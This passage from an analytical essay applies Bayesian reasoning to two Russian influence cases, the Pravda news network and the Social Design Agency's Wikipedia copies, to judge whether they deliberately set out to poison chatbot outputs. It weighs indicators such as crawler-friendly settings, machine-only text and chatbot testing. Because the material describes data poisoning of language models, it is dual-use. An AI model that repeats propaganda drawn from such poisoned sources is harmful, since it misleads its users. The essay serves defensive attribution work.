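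The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam misread the Americans' intentions too, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. He also couldn't believe the Americans would really destroy his government, and his officials thought they could still make a deal.

Both sides of the Pravda debate reason this way. In its usability argument, the American Sunlight Project assumes that an operator who wanted human readers would build the kind of site a competent publisher would. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the operators are exploiting data voids, on the grounds that anyone doing so would concentrate on niche topics, as a careful researcher would. TigerWeb's customer may be neither competent nor careful. Analysts who specialize in language models may also overestimate how much a web developer in Crimea thought about them in 2023.

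Heuer's advice to form a group of people with different backgrounds helps somewhat here. The group should probably include someone who has worked in Russian state contracting and someone who has run a cheap network of websites to make money.

### Seeing one plan

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Outsiders don't see the confusion behind a decision, so they assume the result was planned. The Illinois report interpreted a holiday login, badly configured software and a worn-out pump as one act of sabotage. Commentators who used Hamilton 68 treated hundreds of people, some of whom simply agreed with RT, as a Russian operation.

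NewsGuard's headline calls the Pravda network "well-funded" and "Moscow-based", but the article names TigerWeb in Crimea as the administrator and gives no figure for the network's funding. Someone in Moscow may well be paying for it, but a cheap system that a small company extended whenever a customer asked would look much the same from outside. An analyst can test for this by trying to explain each feature separately, using local reasons its maker might have had, and then checking whether anything left over requires a common plan.

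### Reasons to find a threat, or to miss one

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and nobody wanted to do that again. The Illinois utility reported the login out of "an abundance of caution", as one of its trustees told Zetter, and each office that passed the story on could feel it was being responsible. Afterwards, the state police and the Department of Homeland Security each said that the other had been in charge of the report. Joe Weiss, the consultant who told the press about it, had been predicting such an attack for years. (He was also among those who complained most loudly that nobody had checked it.)

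Organisations that study influence operations depend on the public's interest in them. NewsGuard's web page for the Pravda audit asks readers for their contact details before they download it and invites them to learn about working with the company. This dependence makes an outside check of their findings more valuable, as it would for a drug company's trial, but it is no reason to think anyone exaggerated on purpose.

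In 2016, Facebook had an incentive not to find foreign interference on its platform, because an advertising company doesn't want to be the place where a foreign government bought influence. AI developers' incentives are less clear. A deliberate attack on their chatbots would alarm customers and might bring regulation. But if nobody attacked them, developers have to explain why their products quote a machine-translated propaganda site at all, so some may prefer to conclude that Russia targeted them deliberately.

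## A worked assessment of two Russian cases

Investigators know the Pravda network from observing its pages, its traffic and the chatbots that cite it, while most of what they know about the Social Design Agency's (SDA) Project 2026 comes from leaked internal papers. Either case could easily distort the assessment of the other, so this section assesses them separately, each with its own priors and result.

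### The two questions

For the Pravda network, the question is whether the people who decide what it publishes wanted to change AI outputs in 2025 and 2026. They may have had different reasons for launching the foreign editions in 2023.

For the SDA, the question is whether the agency itself wanted its copies of Wikipedia to change AI outputs, which is separate from what its customer intended. Project 2026 includes the German copy, and a separate proposal covers the Armenian one.

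The explanations must not overlap for the calculation to work. An operation is "real" if the operator wanted to change AI outputs and did some work for that purpose, even if it also wanted human readers or credit. It is "performative" if the operator presented its work as a way to influence AI but did not care whether it succeeded. Everything else is "incidental". This definition of "real" is broad, and requiring AI to be the main aim would lower the probabilities for "real".

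The priors for the Pravda network are 0.35 for real, 0.15 for performative and 0.50 for incidental. TigerWeb was building similar sites long before chatbots, which favours the incidental explanation. But by 2025 anyone running such a network could have read that it was influencing chatbots, and might have started doing so deliberately. The performative explanation has the lowest prior because nobody has found the operators selling the network as a way to reach AI.

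Before reading the plans, the priors for the SDA are 0.25 for sincerity, 0.25 for show and 0.50 for the incidental explanation. Sincerity and show are equally weighted because the agency has inflated its results but has worked hard to get advertisements past Facebook. Alyukov and colleagues cite research that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The incidental explanation has a prior of half because a propagandist can copy an encyclopedia for people to read. Ruwiki, an openly Russian rival to Wikipedia that began in 2023, copied Wikipedia's entries and then changed the ones that matter to the Kremlin. Baker and Bengani found that it describes the 2022 massacre in Bucha as a "provocation".

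### Ten indicators

Each number in the next table is the probability that an investigator with full access would find the indicator if the explanation were true. The numbers are the author's judgement. Only the 0.91 for crawler settings is based on a measurement, the share of misinformation sites that do not fully block any AI crawler. "Never looked for" includes cases where no outsider had the access needed to look.

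| Indicator | Real | Performative | Incidental | Reason for the ratings | Pravda network | SDA's Wikipedia copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few human readers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Much propaganda fails to find readers | Observed | Never looked for |
| High volume | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Automation is cheap and big numbers impress customers | Observed | Not observed; 200,000 pages claimed |
| Settings that admit crawlers | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Most such sites have them | Observed | Never looked for |
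| Text meant only for machines | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | Useless to human visitors | Never looked for | Never looked for |
| Content chosen to fill data voids | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Takes research that only results would repay | Not observed; the sites copy everything | Not observed; the Armenian plan picks the most-read pages |
| Timing around events | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | People follow the news | Observed | Observed in Armenia |
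| Measurement of chatbot answers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Mainly useful to someone who wants results | Never looked for | Not observed; the files are incomplete |
| Internal targets for AI | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | A show for a paymaster needs paperwork | Never looked for | Observed |
| Public boasting about AI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | Attracts customers but also blocks | Not observed; Dougan is another operator | Not observed |
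| Repair of technical faults | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Most operators fix some faults | Observed once | Never looked for |

Some of these ratings need defending. Volume gets similar ratings under all three explanations because mass copying also occurs in campaigns with an obvious human audience. Marinier and Châtelet (2026), in *Noise Without Effect*, a CheckFirst study of Armenia's election, examined 56 fake news sites that the Russian operation Storm-1516 aimed at the country. The sites published 37,370 articles in seven months, and almost 95% were duplicates. Some still contained a language model's replies to its operators, including a complaint that the text couldn't be rewritten because it wasn't a journalistic article. Accounts on X were promoting the operation's stories to people at the same time. (Storm-1516 may want to reach chatbots too, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

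Timing slightly favours the incidental explanation. New Pravda editions have appeared around big events, and UTS (2025) mentions claims that the network tried to influence chatbots before elections in Australia and Japan. But a network that publishes every day in dozens of languages will be active before every election, whatever its purpose. Marinier and Châtelet found only 11 articles in the French edition about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan or the Armenian election in the month to 22 May 2026, about two weeks before the vote. They searched through Google, so they may have missed some.

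Unlike in the earlier invented example, the rating for internal targets is higher under the performative explanation than under the real one. The SDA gets its money by writing proposals, and it could hardly stage an AI campaign for its customer without one. The wording of the target doesn't help to identify a bluff. "Six AI platforms a month" is the same kind of quota as the 60 cartoons and 180 memes that VSquare quotes from the 2024 leak for a project aimed at Germany and France, but the agency also set quotas for work it carried out, and some of its cartoons appeared in Facebook advertisements. The 0.05 under the incidental explanation allows for forgery, or for "train" meaning something unrelated to chatbots' answers.

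The one repair in the Pravda case concerns web addresses. The American Sunlight Project noticed that the Hungarian, Japanese and Romanian editions were sending visitors to oddly formatted addresses, apparently by mistake, and that the operators later reversed this but left the broken scrolling and overlapping pictures alone. This is weak evidence that they care more about addresses, which crawlers follow, than about readers, because wrong addresses could also disrupt the network's own automation, so most operators would fix them.

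### The Pravda network

Several of the indicators (high volume, indiscriminate copying, standard crawler settings and few readers) may come from a single decision to automate cheaply. The evidence on readership, volume and the redirect error also comes from a single source, the American Sunlight Project's report.

The calculation therefore uses only one item from this group, the low readership, which favours the real explanation over the incidental one more than the other items do. The remaining evidence is the timing and the lack of public boasting.

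| | Real | Performative | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Cheap automation, represented by few readers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Timing around events | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No public boasting | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Prior multiplied by all three | 0.126 | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| Posterior | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

This evidence raises the probability of a real attempt from 0.35 to 0.37, which is too small a change to alter the view of someone who starts out either suspicious of the network or sceptical that it made such an attempt.

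Grouping the evidence differently would change the result considerably. If readership, volume, crawler settings and the repair each counted as independent evidence, the real explanation would rise to 0.48 and overtake the incidental one, which would be at 0.41. If the indiscriminate copying counted separately from readership, the real explanation would fall to 0.31.

The calculation leaves out the chatbot audits because they measure effect, and their estimates of its size differ. Greene and Shapiro found that models sometimes cite the Pravda network, but that the best-performing model depends on the measure. Google's Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, while only Anthropic's Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives. These differences are more likely to come from the developers' choices than from anything the operators did.

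An analyst could report the result like this:

It is unlikely (about 37%) that the people who run the Pravda network were trying in 2025 and 2026 to change what AI systems say. There is a roughly even chance (about 52%) that any effect on AI was a by-product of other aims.

Confidence in both judgements is low because nobody outside the operations has seen the operators' instructions, contracts or internal messages, and because the estimate depends heavily on the priors.

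### The Social Design Agency's copies of Wikipedia

The AI targets, the claimed 200,000 pages and the decision to edit the most-read pages all come from leaked planning papers, so the calculation counts them as one group, using only the AI targets. The timing has some support outside the leak, because domain records date the three Armenian copies to January 2026, five months before the election.

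Marinier and Châtelet link the SDA to SNG-Media, whose news sites credited images to one of those copies. Russian business records show that both hold stakes in an organisation called Caspian 2030, which Britain sanctioned in May 2026 as "a new SDA vehicle". This makes it more likely that the agency was behind the copies, but ownership records are not evidence of what it hoped to achieve, so the ratings stay the same.

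The lack of chatbot tests in the files is harder to use. In the Pravda case, nobody has any internal records to search, so the absence of such tests is simply missing evidence and has no effect on the calculation. It would be evidence of absence if investigators had the agency's complete records and found no tests. The leak is somewhere between the two, because the chats probably came from the customer's account. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a log of chatbot tests, if it existed, would be among the published files. The probability of finding no log is then

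1 − (0.25 × 0.6) = 0.85

under the real explanation and 0.975 under the performative one. With complete records, the figures would be 0.4 and 0.9.

| | Real | Performative | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Planning papers, represented by the AI targets | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Timing around the Armenian election | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No public boasting | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
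| No chatbot tests in the incomplete files | 0.85 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Prior multiplied by all four | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.015 |
| Posterior | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Nearly all of the change in this assessment comes from the planning papers, which lower the probability of the incidental explanation from 0.50 to 0.10. The drop is partly due to how the explanations are defined, since an operator that writes AI targets into its plans either means them or is making a show of them. We can't tell from the papers which of the two it is.

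Other parts of the leak don't resolve this either. The agency reported quickly when it had results to show. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* dates one internal report to 9 June 2025, five days after the fake video it describes went online. In that report, the agency estimated that the story could have reached 86 million views, a figure RFE/RL couldn't verify. Published accounts of the leak mention no such report on chatbots, so the AI work had probably produced little worth showing by the time the files ended. That could mean the project was sincere but slow or failing, or that it was staged and had barely begun.

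The customer's behaviour counts slightly against a pure bluff. According to Laine and colleagues, Sofia Zakharova, the Kremlin official in the chats, demanded to know why the agency's head had kept notes of closed meetings. Somebody was also telling her how often he was in the office. Inventing results for a customer this watchful would be risky, and she could check them by asking a chatbot herself. But these messages are about security after the 2024 leak. In the messages about results, staff told her about press coverage ("Deutsche Welle is writing about us"), which suggests that she rewarded coverage.

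An analyst could report three judgements:

The agency very likely (about 90%) either tried to influence AI systems with its copies of Wikipedia or made a show of trying. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because reporters confirmed parts of the leak through independent records but did not confirm the German plan itself.

There is about a 45% chance that the attempt was real. Confidence in that figure is low because no available evidence distinguishes a real attempt from a staged one.

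Whether Zakharova herself wanted chatbots to change is a third question, and the published files are too thin to put a number on it.

### Changing the priors and the ratings

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except for one row that changes two. For the Pravda network, the two ratings that affect the result most are how often ordinary propaganda networks end up with few readers and how likely an operator targeting AI would be to follow events. An operator interested only in training data would gain nothing from following events. For the SDA, the two ratings are how likely the AI targets would be if the agency had no interest in AI and how likely a log of chatbot tests would be to appear in the leak.

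| Case and change | Real | Performative | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pravda network**, as above | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Priors of a believer (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Priors of a sceptic (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Few readers 0.3 instead of 0.6 if incidental | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Timing 0.3 instead of 0.5 if real | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| A believer's priors and few readers 0.3 if incidental | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
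| **SDA's Wikipedia copies**, as above | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Priors that trust the agency (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Priors that distrust it (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Priors that doubt any AI aim (0.15, 0.15, 0.70) | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| AI targets 0.20 instead of 0.05 if incidental | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| A log certain to appear in the leak if it existed | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

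The ranking of the explanations for the Pravda network depends on how many readers propaganda networks usually get. With the original numbers, the most likely explanation is that any effect on AI systems is incidental. If such networks usually get more readers than the original rating assumes, it becomes more likely that the network really targets AI systems. Nobody has measured their usual readership, so this rating is uncertain.

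The network's visible features still can't justify near-certainty. Even the combined row, which favours the real explanation twice over, ends at 74%, well short of the 95% that "almost certainly" usually implies. With the original ratings, an analyst would have to start at about 95% to finish at 95%. Supporting DFRLab's phrase "almost certainly intended" would therefore take evidence that isn't in the table.

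The performative explanation stays at 15% or below in every Pravda row, but this is a weak finding because its probability started low and there was little evidence to raise it. That probability would change immediately if TigerWeb's customer turned out to be sending press reports about chatbots to a superior.

The main conclusion about the SDA is more robust. The combined probability that the agency tried or pretended to influence AI is at least 70% in every row. Whether the analyst judges that it tried or only pretended depends almost entirely on how much they trusted the agency beforehand.

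### Evidence that would change the results

The next table gives the probability of a real attempt after each observation, first if investigators found it and then if they searched thoroughly and did not find it. The calculations use the original ratings and two more sets of the author's judgements. Payment tied to chatbots' answers has a probability of 0.2 under the real explanation, 0.02 under the performative one and 0.001 under the incidental one. For a quick move to new domains after a developer blocks the old ones without announcing it, the probabilities are 0.26, 0.09 and 0.05.

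| Observation | Pravda network, now 0.37 | SDA's Wikipedia copies, now 0.45 | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of staff testing chatbots' answers | 0.93 or 0.20 | 0.87 or 0.29 | Intelligence services, police or another leaker; AI companies might find the questions in their own records |
| Text or server rules meant only for AI crawlers | 0.93 or 0.32 | 0.80 or 0.40 | Anyone, for pages still online; hosting companies hold the server records |
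| Payment tied to measured changes in answers | 0.97 or 0.32 | 0.91 or 0.40 | Reporters who hold the SDA files; intelligence services or a leaker for TigerWeb |
| Internal targets for AI | 0.70 or 0.18 | Already observed | A leaker or an intelligence service with access to TigerWeb or its customer |
| A quick move to new domains after an unannounced block | 0.73 or 0.32 | Three known sites already offline | An AI developer |

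For the Pravda network, the easiest of these is to check whether the sites treat AI crawlers differently from other visitors. A negative result would lower the estimate only from 37% to 32%, but a positive result would be stronger evidence than everything known so far about the sites' design.

Internal logs are the only item in the table that would be very informative about both cases whether investigators found them or not. But they would have to be complete, because a few hundred emails from one TigerWeb employee wouldn't show that nobody else was testing chatbots.

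CheckFirst's archive may already contain useful evidence. According to ISD figures reported by Pulse-Z, the network published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 in 2024. On 6 March 2025, NewsGuard announced that the network had infected Western chatbots. If output jumped in the days after that announcement, the operators may have been responding to it, either because they wanted more influence on AI or because their customer now did. If output rose earlier, a more likely cause is the English option that the American Sunlight Project had already seen them adding to most foreign-language editions. A weekly count of articles would help to decide between these explanations.

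Reporters who have the leaked SDA files could check them for a price for the AI work, which no published account gives. JAMnews reports that the leak contains price lists for front research centres, including one in Israel that cost 1.5 million roubles a month to run, plus 3 million for distributing content and paying influencers. If the files also include a price for the AI work, its wording might show whether the customer was paying for edited pages, a monthly count of AI platforms or different answers.
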